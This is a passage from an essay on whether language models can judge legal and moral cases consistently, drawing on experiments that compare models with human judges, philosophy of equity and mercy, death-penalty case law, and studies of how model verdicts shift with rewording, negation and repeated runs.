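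They illustrated the point with GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024). Under varying instructions, they asked each model, in the role of a Supreme Court justice, whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional.

| Instruction on how to interpret the constitution | Answer from both models |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Follow a liberal approach that lets the constitution's meaning develop | Yes |
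| Follow the text's original public meaning (short description) | No |
| Follow the original public meaning, but treat it as often unclear and fill the gaps with precedent and moral reasoning | Yes |

The last two instructions both describe originalism, the view that judges should follow what the text meant to the public when it became law. Lawyers disagree about which description is better, so a judge who picks one has already decided much of the case. Coan and Surden offer their small test only as an illustration. But the two models gave the same answer to every prompt, here and on a second question about race in university admissions, so the choice of instruction mattered more than the choice of model.

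Coan and Surden acknowledge that the analogy with physics can mislead. Moving a judgment can change a great deal even if the same amount of judgment is still needed. If Congress settled once what excuses a benefit debt, Marta and Joseph would get the same answer, and voters could find out who had chosen it. Frankel wanted the same for sentencing. But the gain depends on where the judgment ends up. If every judge writes her own prompt, the judges' old disagreements will return through their prompts. Prosecutors' bargains over the facts similarly brought inconsistency back under the sentencing table.

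Coan and Surden also acknowledge that some constitutional cases are easy, with a clear answer that most lawyers accept, and think models might help decide those. Their objection concerns hard cases.

### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

A direct comparison of people and models under a rule and a standard began with an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2022), reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide a realistic but invented lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in another, and the judge had to choose which state's law governed the damages. The injured plaintiff would get $750,000 under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000.

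Klerman and Spamann told some judges that they were sitting in Wyoming and others that they were in South Dakota. Wyoming follows a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which for a question like this usually means the state where both parties live. The correct decision on the same facts therefore depended on the court. The researchers also varied the state where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

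They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary with the same title, add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. Being sympathetic gave a party no advantage, but the judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard.

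Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to language models in "Silicon Formalism" (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, though some other models made mistakes. The judges had followed the law 52% of the time, when choosing at random between the two states' laws would be right about half the time.

Posner and Saran's 52% figure counts any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done. But they point out that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her rather than making a mistake. Discretion can't explain departures under the Wyoming rule, which required the judge only to notice where the accident happened. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

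Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have wanted to compensate the victim in full. The law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of the cases, and the judges applied it in only 31%. This can explain only some of the errors. If every judge chose one of the two laws, the percentages imply that about 19 of the 61 wrongly spared the plaintiff the cap, while about ten wrongly imposed it and cost the plaintiff $500,000. Concern for victims doesn't explain those ten. They may have misread the rule, found the materials confusing or run short of time. (Federal judges also usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one, and the experiment may have underrated them for that reason.)

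On a question with a definite legal answer, the strongest models were both more consistent and more accurate than the judges. This supports premise 4, that worse errors would not cancel the gain in consistency, at least where the law settles the answer. Posner and Saran leave open whether such strict judging is better overall. In the lecture summarised by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner suggested that models may judge strictly because they learn from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out their unstated motives. Prompting doesn't easily change this, since in *Judge AI* Posner and Saran had tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge.

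The perfect score under the standard is harder to interpret than the one under the rule. "Most significant relationship" is open to argument, and a model that always interprets it the same way has in effect replaced the standard with its own rule. Here, that rule produced the answer that the researchers, and most courts, would give. Where lawyers disagree about what a standard requires, nobody could score the model's answers as right or wrong, and perfect uniformity would show only that the model always interpreted the standard the same way.

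### Twenty-one private rules

Human judges also turn standards into private rules. In Harris County, Texas, a rule requires the county to promptly release people accused of most minor offences without asking for money bail. A standard applies to the more serious misdemeanours, for which a magistrate may demand money only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person is likely to flee or is a danger to others.

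*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* uses decision trees to show how the magistrates used that discretion in 22,361 cases. With at most five questions in a row, about matters such as age and earlier warrants, the trees reproduced at least 85% of the rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This figure overstates the trees' accuracy because the researchers first excluded the roughly 18% of rulings that no good tree could explain. For a magistrate with a typical share of excluded rulings, 85% of the remainder is about 70% of all rulings.

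The magistrates differed much more than their regularity might suggest. Age mattered to all of them, but in different ways. The models of magistrates 4 and 9 in the study gave opposite answers for 94% of the defendants aged 24 or younger. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most informative facts. That doesn't prove prejudice, since race may stand in for facts missing from the records, but no lawmaker had told the magistrates to consider it.

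The county thus had one published standard, but its magistrates applied something close to 21 unpublished rules. A young defendant's lawyer could not object to magistrate 4's treatment of age, because nobody, perhaps not even the magistrate, had stated it before the researchers drew the tree. The researchers want to keep the magistrates, and suggest using the trees to train them and show them where they disagree. If the county instead replaced them with a single language model, young defendants would no longer depend on which magistrate heard their case. But a lawyer still couldn't challenge how the model treated age and race until someone had worked that out.

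## Equity, mercy and judging the individual

Nobody who writes a rule foresees every case. Suppose the benefits office accepts requests for a waiver only within 60 days of its letter demanding repayment. Lena, who was overpaid through no fault of her own, spent those 60 days in a coma. An official or a program that applied the rule perfectly would make her repay.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that all law is general, but that on some subjects no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore states what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When the general words don't fit a case, the judge should say what the lawgiver would have said had he been present. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

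An official who follows Aristotle would start from the purpose of the deadline, presumably to get debts settled quickly, and ask whether the people who set it would have wanted it to count against someone who was unconscious. They almost certainly would not, so she would consider Lena's request. She would be acting justly rather than doing Lena a favour, because Aristotle insists that equity is a kind of justice, better than the letter of the law but not better than justice itself.

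Equity is compatible with premise 1, that a reliable moral judge treats like cases alike. The judge supplies words that the lawgiver "would have put into his law", and those words would cover anyone in a coma. The next unconscious claimant therefore has a good argument for the same waiver Lena received. However, equity makes officials agree less often, because they have to guess what the lawgiver would have said. If a depressed claimant left his post unopened for two months, one official might think the lawgiver would have excused him and another might not.

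### Rosa's fine

Rosa knew that her payment was too high, told nobody and spent the money. Suppose the law adds a $500 fine for doing that. An official reviews her file, finds nothing the lawgiver overlooked, and concludes that she deserves the fine. He then learns that she has only a few months to live, and he cancels it. Her prognosis does not change what she did, so the fine is still just, and cancelling it is an act of mercy rather than equity.

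Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, defines mercy as charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than they deserve. On this definition, cancelling the fine is mercy, whereas writing off the $2,400 debt itself is closer to a creditor giving up money she had a right, but no duty, to collect.

In *Equity and Mercy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1993) links the two ideas more closely. She contrasts an early Greek idea of justice, in which a penalty restores a balance whatever the wrongdoer's story, with the approach of a judge who considers that story in detail, much as a reader follows a character in a novel. She thinks such a judge will tend towards leniency. As Tasioulas reports her reasoning, people face so many obstacles to obeying the law that a closer look reveals mitigating facts much more often than aggravating ones.

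Tasioulas replies that this doesn't explain why a judge should not raise the penalty when a closer look reveals something worse. Equity could in principle increase penalties, and Scotland's highest criminal court long claimed a power to punish obviously criminal acts that no existing law covered. He thinks the better explanation is that people are entitled to know in advance what the law may do to them. On this view, the office could excuse Lena from the deadline but could not fine a claimant for something no rule had forbidden.

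In *Mercy and Legal Justice* (1986), Jeffrie Murphy doubted that judges have any use for mercy. By his argument, if Rosa's illness makes a $500 fine harsher than she deserves, a just official must take that into account, and lowering the fine is simply justice. If it doesn't, lowering the fine is unjust because she gets less than she deserves. A judge moved by the offender in front of him may also forget his duty to uphold a system that protects everyone else. Murphy did accept mercy from people who give up rights of their own, such as creditors, but this doesn't help Rosa's official much because the fine isn't owed to him personally.

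Tasioulas answers that the first half of the dilemma uses "justice" too broadly, to cover every moral consideration. His example is a father who breaks a law requiring smoke detectors and then loses his whole family in a fire. The father was as careless as anyone else who broke that law, and his carelessness did far more harm, so he doesn't deserve a lighter penalty, but imposing the full penalty would still be cruel. Against the second half, Tasioulas argues that calling a lenient verdict unjust doesn't settle the matter, because the just verdict may be cruel and someone has to decide which consideration matters more.

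The English murder case *Duffy* shows the difference in practice. A woman killed her violent husband after he had gone to bed. In 1949 the appeal court rejected her plea of provocation, so in law she was fully guilty of murder. But the jury had recommended mercy. The authorities commuted her death sentence to life imprisonment and released her in less than three years. Murphy could say that a better law of provocation would have reached the same result as a matter of justice. That may be true of Duffy, but it is harder to say of the father, because his misfortune came after his offence.

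### Does everyone in the same position have a claim?

Suppose Tom also hid an overpayment and is also dying, but his official makes him pay the fine. The philosopher Ross Harrison argued that mercy, if it means anything, is permission to treat identical cases differently, and that a state should not use it. Perry, in *Mercy*, reports a consensus that mercy is in some sense unconstrained, since a person who can show it could always be harsh instead. If mercy is a gift, Tom has no grounds for complaint, though most people in his position would feel that they did.

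Tasioulas thinks that mercy needs reasons, and he lists four that courts have recognised:

- a deprived or brutal upbringing
- circumstances that made the law unusually hard to obey
- a misfortune that punishment would make much worse
- sincere repentance.

All of these reasons for mercy can recur. If a fatal illness was a good reason to spare Rosa, it is also a reason to spare Tom. Tasioulas goes further and argues that judges have a duty to show mercy. A judge must impose the just penalty, and in his view only another duty could justify departing from it. People may choose whom to help with their own money, because helping everyone in need would ruin them, but an official who spares every dying offender takes on no such burden. The judge Richard Posner thought the public bore the burden, because lighter sentences lead to more crime and more victims. Tasioulas questions the evidence for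 that, and says it would count against mercy only if the point of punishment were to produce good consequences.

If Tasioulas is right, mercy can be as consistent as any other part of judging, and a program could apply his list. Perry would say that the result wasn't mercy, because a merciful person has to overcome a motive to be harsh. On his analysis, a program without that motive could cancel every dying claimant's fine without showing mercy. Even so, Rosa and Tom would seem to lose nothing if the decision didn't count as mercy.

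Perry's main example also shows that the same punishment can count as mercy or as ordinary justice, depending on who decides it. In 1999 a federal court in Texas convicted Sharanda Jones, a first offender, of conspiracy to distribute cocaine, and the judge sentenced her to life without parole. In 2015 President Obama cut the sentence to the 16 years she had already served, because he thought the punishment didn't fit the crime. Legally that was an act of mercy, but Perry points out that 16 years would have been an ordinary just sentence if the judge had imposed it at the start.

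### Two people who stayed in the car

The US Supreme Court has had to decide how far a state may remove this kind of judgment. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), it struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, largely because juries had so little guidance that nobody could explain why only some murderers were sentenced to death. North Carolina responded with a uniform rule that imposed a death sentence for every first-degree murder.

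James Woodson sat in a car as lookout while two other men robbed a shop and one of them shot the cashier dead. He said that one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Under the new mandatory death penalty, none of this could affect his sentence. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court overturned his death sentence. In the leading opinion, the justices objected that the law left no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind", a phrase that covers both mercy and equity. They also doubted that the law would produce uniform sentences, because under earlier mandatory laws, juries that thought death too harsh had often used their discretion over the verdict and refused to convict.

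Ohio instead used a checklist, under which a murderer convicted under its law would be sentenced to death unless the victim had brought about the offence, the killer had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of mental illness or deficiency. Sandra Lockett, who was 21, waited in the getaway car during the robbery of a pawnshop. The pawnbroker grabbed a robber's gun, which went off and killed him. Lockett's age, her small part in the crime and the lack of any plan to kill were not on the list, so the judge sentenced her to death. The man who had held the gun avoided a death sentence by pleading guilty and testifying.

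In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant facing the death penalty must be able to offer anything about her character, her record or the offence as a reason for a lesser sentence. A state therefore cannot restrict mitigating facts to a fixed list in capital cases. Particularists would recognise the point, though the court was interpreting the constitution and took no view on holism about reasons.

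Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that *Lockett* would make arbitrariness in death sentences official rather than remove it. In 1990 Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the court's two demands were incompatible, since *Furman* required limits on the jury's discretion and *Lockett* forbade them. He said that he would stop enforcing *Lockett*. Justice Harry Blackmun came to agree in 1994 that nobody could satisfy both demands, and concluded that the death penalty had to be abolished.

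A state can try to meet both demands by limiting who is eligible for a death sentence while letting the jury spare anyone for any reason. Discretion then works only in the defendant's favour. But leniency for some defendants can be unfair to the others. A study of murder cases in Georgia found that, after allowing for many other facts, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. If juries spare killers more readily when the victim is Black, each act of leniency may look humane on its own, but the pattern is unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still upheld McCleskey's death sentence, partly because it regarded discretion as essential to criminal justice.

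### The likeable defendant

Sympathy can also affect judges who have no legal reason to consider it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Across four versions of the appeal, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a weak precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision.

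The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45%, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about eight judges for each version. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention what the defendant was like. In a larger experiment, reported in *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and also found no clear effect of precedent.

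In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the 2016 case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law rather than their sympathies.

When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o this appeal for *Judge AI*, it decided as the students had. They tried to make it decide more like the judges by, among other things, asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy, but nothing they tried worked. GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

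Posner and Saran think the study reflects better on the judges than on the model. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. They also quote a blunter version of Posner's point about law students, that GPT-4o must be the worse judge unless students judge better than professionals. A summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), allows that strict judging might be useful where emotion could cloud a decision. The language model Claude drafted that summary, and Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

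The argument from students is weak. Experienced judges are better than students at many things, but they may still have picked up bad habits. Sympathy in this experiment is also a poor example of equity or mercy. Equity needs a fact that the lawgiver would have wanted to count, and it is hard to think of a lawgiver who would want an appeal to depend on whether the defendant is likeable. Mercy, as Tasioulas describes it, applies only after a court has established guilt and worked out the just penalty. The judges also gave no reason that the next defendant could use. In his lecture at Chicago, Posner objected that the reasons an AI model gives may not be what actually determined its decision, but the same was evidently true of these judges.

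The judges' indifference to the precedent is easier to defend, since the precedent was weak. But GPT-4o seems to have been right about sympathy, and the judges wrong. That doesn't show what GPT-4o would do in Lena's case, where the rule itself gives the wrong result.

Human judges also sometimes follow a rule they dislike. Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". To limit the harm, she may rule orally instead of publishing an opinion, urge the higher court to reconsider its approach, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they had better settle. Comparing verdicts alone would not reveal her reluctance or these efforts.

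### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict that Lena's case raises. They ran six experiments with short invented cases in which a legal rule supported one outcome and the circumstances supported another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases, as did members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. Together they made about 50,000 decisions.

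People tended to balance the rule against the justice of the case, but the models didn't. The models largely ignored justice, in both their verdicts and their reasoning, when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

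A model like this would handle Lena's request badly if told to follow the law and well if told to be just, but the second instruction creates a new problem. Suppose Carl also missed the 60-day deadline, because he forgot. The first instruction would lead the model to refuse both of them, while the second might lead it to excuse both, on the ground that neither deserves to suffer for the office's mistake. Aristotle's judge would keep the deadline for Carl and lift it for Lena, because the judge starts from the law and asks what the lawmaker would have wanted. As with Coan and Surden's constitutional questions, whoever writes the model's instruction largely decides the outcome.

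The models' verdicts also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, and reports the same pattern in prison terms. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), people and models answered 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often within the human range, but their answers were much less spread out than people's.

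Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. If 70 of 100 officials would excuse Lena, she has a 70% chance of the right verdict. A model that follows the law and always refuses her removes that chance, much as the program that copied Nadia removed the heavier patient's chance of a kidney.

The gap between people and models extends to agreements between private parties. *AI and the Law*, Katz's account of his research, describes experiments on contracts in which one side runs into serious hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or even shared the loss, while GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. Aristotle would have called the people equitable, his word for someone who takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. Strict enforcement isn't necessarily a fault in a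 judge, who has to consider people who relied on the contract, but it is a worrying default for a program that decides whether to collect Joseph's $2,400.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both sets of experiments, but the strictness persisted through at least one replacement, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also strict in "Silicon Formalism". A later test suggests that newer models take more account of circumstances. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad ones, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances and one that relied on grounds the law didn't support. The researchers then used 128 of the cases to check which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

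| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |

The four models came closest to the court in 84% to 94% of cases. Of their 53 misses, 39 were too rigid, so the old tendency remains, though it is much weaker and barely present in Gemini. Three smaller, downloadable models missed far more often, in 34% to 66% of cases, and mostly in the other direction.

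Tu and colleagues also built a system around one of the smaller models, with separate agents to establish the facts and a library of past court decisions in similar cases. It came closest to the court in 85% of cases, compared with 55% for the model alone. When they replaced the recordings with written descriptions, the figure fell to 66%. Written descriptions evidently leave out some of what matters about a person, as they would leave out Joseph's confusion at the counter.

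These results don't overturn Katz and Zamir's. Katz and Zamir deliberately used cases in which law and justice conflict, whereas in many ordinary criminal cases the law requires the judge to weigh the circumstances. The results also score a model by whether it matches the court's decision. If a court had held Lena to the deadline, a model that excused her would be marked wrong.

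## Whether a language model's verdict survives rewording

According to premise 3, a machine could treat like cases alike more fully than people do. This is easy to grant for a fixed formula, which never reads Joseph's letter. A language model does read it, so its verdict might depend on how he wrote it, or might change if the office submits the same letter again.

Invariance and repeat stability need separate tests. For example, a model that decided by coin toss would be invariant, because Joseph's chances would be the same under every wording, but it would have no repeat stability.

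### Why the same letter can get two answers

One cause of varying verdicts is that a model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree set by its temperature. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable one, so it should give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

In practice some variation remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on which server handles the request and how busy it is. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) lists these as likely causes, but outsiders can't confirm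 them because the companies keep their systems secret.

The software around a model can also change. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked the same version of GPT-4o one trolley question on two days in March, nine days apart. The model answered yes 30% of the time on the first day and 14% on the second. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered its safety filters, but he hadn't saved the technical data that might have shown whether it had.

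A language model's verdict can change with the wording even when the temperature is set to 0, because the model calculates its probabilities from the exact text, including the punctuation, the labels on the options and the order of the paragraphs. It has no separate list of the facts of a case. Two letters that state the same facts in different words are therefore different inputs, and only training can teach the model to treat them alike.

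### Asking again in the same words

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 American federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. They used a model to condense each case into five paragraphs with new names, then asked three leading models of the time which side should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

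Those percentages make the models sound more erratic than they were. A question counted as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differed, and in that case two answers picked at random would disagree only 10% of the time. The questions had also divided experienced judges, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that they required a model to weigh all the issues in a case rather than one focused point. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

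That is little comfort to the losing party. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who decided a hard custody case by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's Supreme Court. Stability also didn't make the models right. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the actual court only 53% of the time.

The National Law Review article reports on 12,000 test runs with four somewhat later models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each task ran 1,000 times at settings meant to maximise consistency. Answers to multiple-choice questions were 97–100% consistent. When the models had to apply the law to new facts, consistency fell to 62–92% on simpler problems and 17–61% on complex ones. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so opposite outcomes must have been rarer than these figures suggest.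 Even on simpler tasks, the best model reached a different conclusion about once in 15 attempts.

The study argues that human inconsistency follows patterns, such as those caused by fatigue, while the models' inconsistency is random. If so, the models' inconsistency at least doesn't single anyone out. But a test that repeats identical text can't reveal patterns that depend on wording.

Models have been steadier on moral questions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had each of four models judge everyday disputes three times. The three verdicts differed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two runs would differ in roughly 3% to 9% of cases. By comparison, about a quarter of people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas changed within about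 a week. The dilemmas and answer scales were different, so the exact gap means little, but people had an advantage because they could remember their first answer.

Newer models did at least as well. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran 100 moral scenarios three times each on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each set-up, the yes-or-no verdict varied across the three runs for between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. The evidence on repeat stability therefore supports premise 3 fairly well for moral questions with a short answer, but much less for long legal problems.

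### Telling the story differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mainly studied what happens to a model's verdict when the text changes. They collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

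Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding that the day had been unusually warm. Two changed the point of view, and six added a short persuasive cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites, and both judged that all of them kept the central conflict. The four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the one the same model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

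| Model | Three runs on the original don't all match | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change in point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The surface edits probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred, far fewer than the change in point of view did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva are slightly too generous in concluding that the surface edits did little more than running the same post again. The first column counts a case if any of three runs differs, while a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of three. If a model varies between two verdicts, one new run on the unchanged post would differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the first column suggests, or in about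 3% to 6% of cases overall.

The persuasive cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-defence unexpectedly made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. These flips aren't clearly errors, since a narrator's refusal to reconsider may be evidence of how he behaved.

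Flips were most common where the original verdict blamed everyone or no one, and rarest where it blamed only the other person. Verdicts that already varied between runs were also the most likely to flip after an edit. In the kidney studies, people likewise hardly ever changed their minds about clear cases. Of the flips from all 11 kinds of edit, 58% changed whether the narrator was judged to blame, and the rest changed only whether the other person was.

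### Does it matter who tells the story?

A changed verdict is a failure of invariance only if the change in wording was morally irrelevant. A sensible reader may discount someone's own account of a quarrel because that person has a stake in it, but take the same events told in the third person as established facts. If the models had reasoned this way, they should have judged the person who wrote the post more favorably in the third-person versions. Instead, they more often blamed everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that a rewrite can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people seem, and either could be morally relevant.

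One of the two rewrites kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" It still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so much of the effect must come from something other than who is speaking. The new question may explain part of it. A woman who forgets a friend's birthday through an honest mistake is at fault but isn't an asshole, so a careful judge could answer the two questions differently. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each format. The 24.3% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the models' failure rate than as the rate itself.

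Demaree-Cotton estimated that framing sways about 20% of people's moral verdicts in the experiments that find an effect. The models look no worse, and they look better on surface edits. An office can also decide in advance, for its own purposes, that a claim's merit can't depend on whether Joseph or a social worker writes the letter. It can then treat any difference between the two verdicts as a fault.

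### Asking the question differently

The way a question is asked can affect a model's verdict as much as the story being judged. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main test, a model gave its verdict and then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that normally holds an operator's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Four models that reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent, with 19.4% of verdicts changing.

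They found that only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three alternative ways of asking. But one of the three was to send the post with no instructions. The models then tended to offer sympathy and practical advice, and another model had to classify each reply as one of five verdicts. When two people tried the same task, they chose the same verdict for only 66% of replies. The low match rate therefore partly reflects how hard the replies were to classify. Agreement between pairs of structured forms was 67.6%.

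The sample for this test also contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts. Among all the posts, 56% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts are the most stable. A more typical mix of posts would probably have produced fewer flips, so the test doesn't establish van Nuenen and Sachdeva's claim that the form of the question matters more than how the story is told.

Himmelreich's trolley experiment shows how easily an effect of wording can be mistaken for a moral view. An earlier study had reported that an OpenAI reasoning model was much more likely than GPT-4o to endorse sacrificing one person to save five. The study's prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" With that prompt, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and no 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full instead of naming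 it, GPT-4o answered yes every time.

Asking "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" also raised the figure, to 99%. That comparison is less clean, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. The same distinction might explain why a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, almost never answered that someone should push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley but answered that it was permissible 92% of the time. Himmelreich judges the model more harshly, because on the trolley problem it kept answering "yes" even when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

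Some of the worst results come from small or old models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, making it no more consistent than choosing at random. The same change altered 20% of the answers from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

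They also found that an earlier study had put certain groups in the same position too often. For example, saving the men, the old people or the pets was usually Case 1. A model with a habit of answering "Case 1" therefore seemed to prefer saving men, old people and pets, though it may have had no such preference.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested coherence instead. They told three small models to reason from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and looked for contradictions between the answers to related questions. In the worst case, 78% of the comparisons contained a contradiction. However, each model gave only three answers per scenario, the questions raised slightly different moral tensions, and another model helped to translate the answers into logic. The result is also little evidence of how coherent leading systems are.

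### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is a harder test because a model must reverse its answer to keep the same verdict. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposed decision in 14 dilemmas, one of them about robbing a store to pay for medical care. Each decision appeared in four phrasings, including "They should" and "They should not", and each model answered 30 times per phrasing. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "They should not" as support for the act. For each model and dilemma, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support across the four phrasings. The average gap was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

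Since that figure compares the two most extreme of four phrasings, it overstates the effect of adding "not". The averages for the plain pair are more informative:

| Group of models | Support when asked "They should" | Support when asked "They should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese commercial | 31% | 27% |
| US commercial | 25% | 40% |
| Small open-source | 29% | 80% |

The small models must often have disagreed with both statements. Someone who thinks an act is optional can consistently deny both that people should do it and that they should not. But small models are unlikely to find so many more acts optional than large ones do, so a failure to process "not" is the more likely explanation. In the commercial models' averages, larger swings on individual dilemmas may cancel out. Individual models also differed widely on the four-phrasing measure, from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude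 Haiku 4.5. The gap did not shrink in a smaller check at a temperature of 0, so random word choice was not the cause.

### Separating the verdict from the answer

A model that says no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" might have no settled view, or it might have one that the yes-or-no format hides. Huang (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The trials used the same 20 dilemmas throughout and varied only the form of the question.

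When a model answers "yes", it gives a verdict on the act, but it also picks a particular word and a position in the list of answers. To separate these factors, Huang reversed the question, swapped the order of the answers and, in some trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang then scored each factor's influence from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none.

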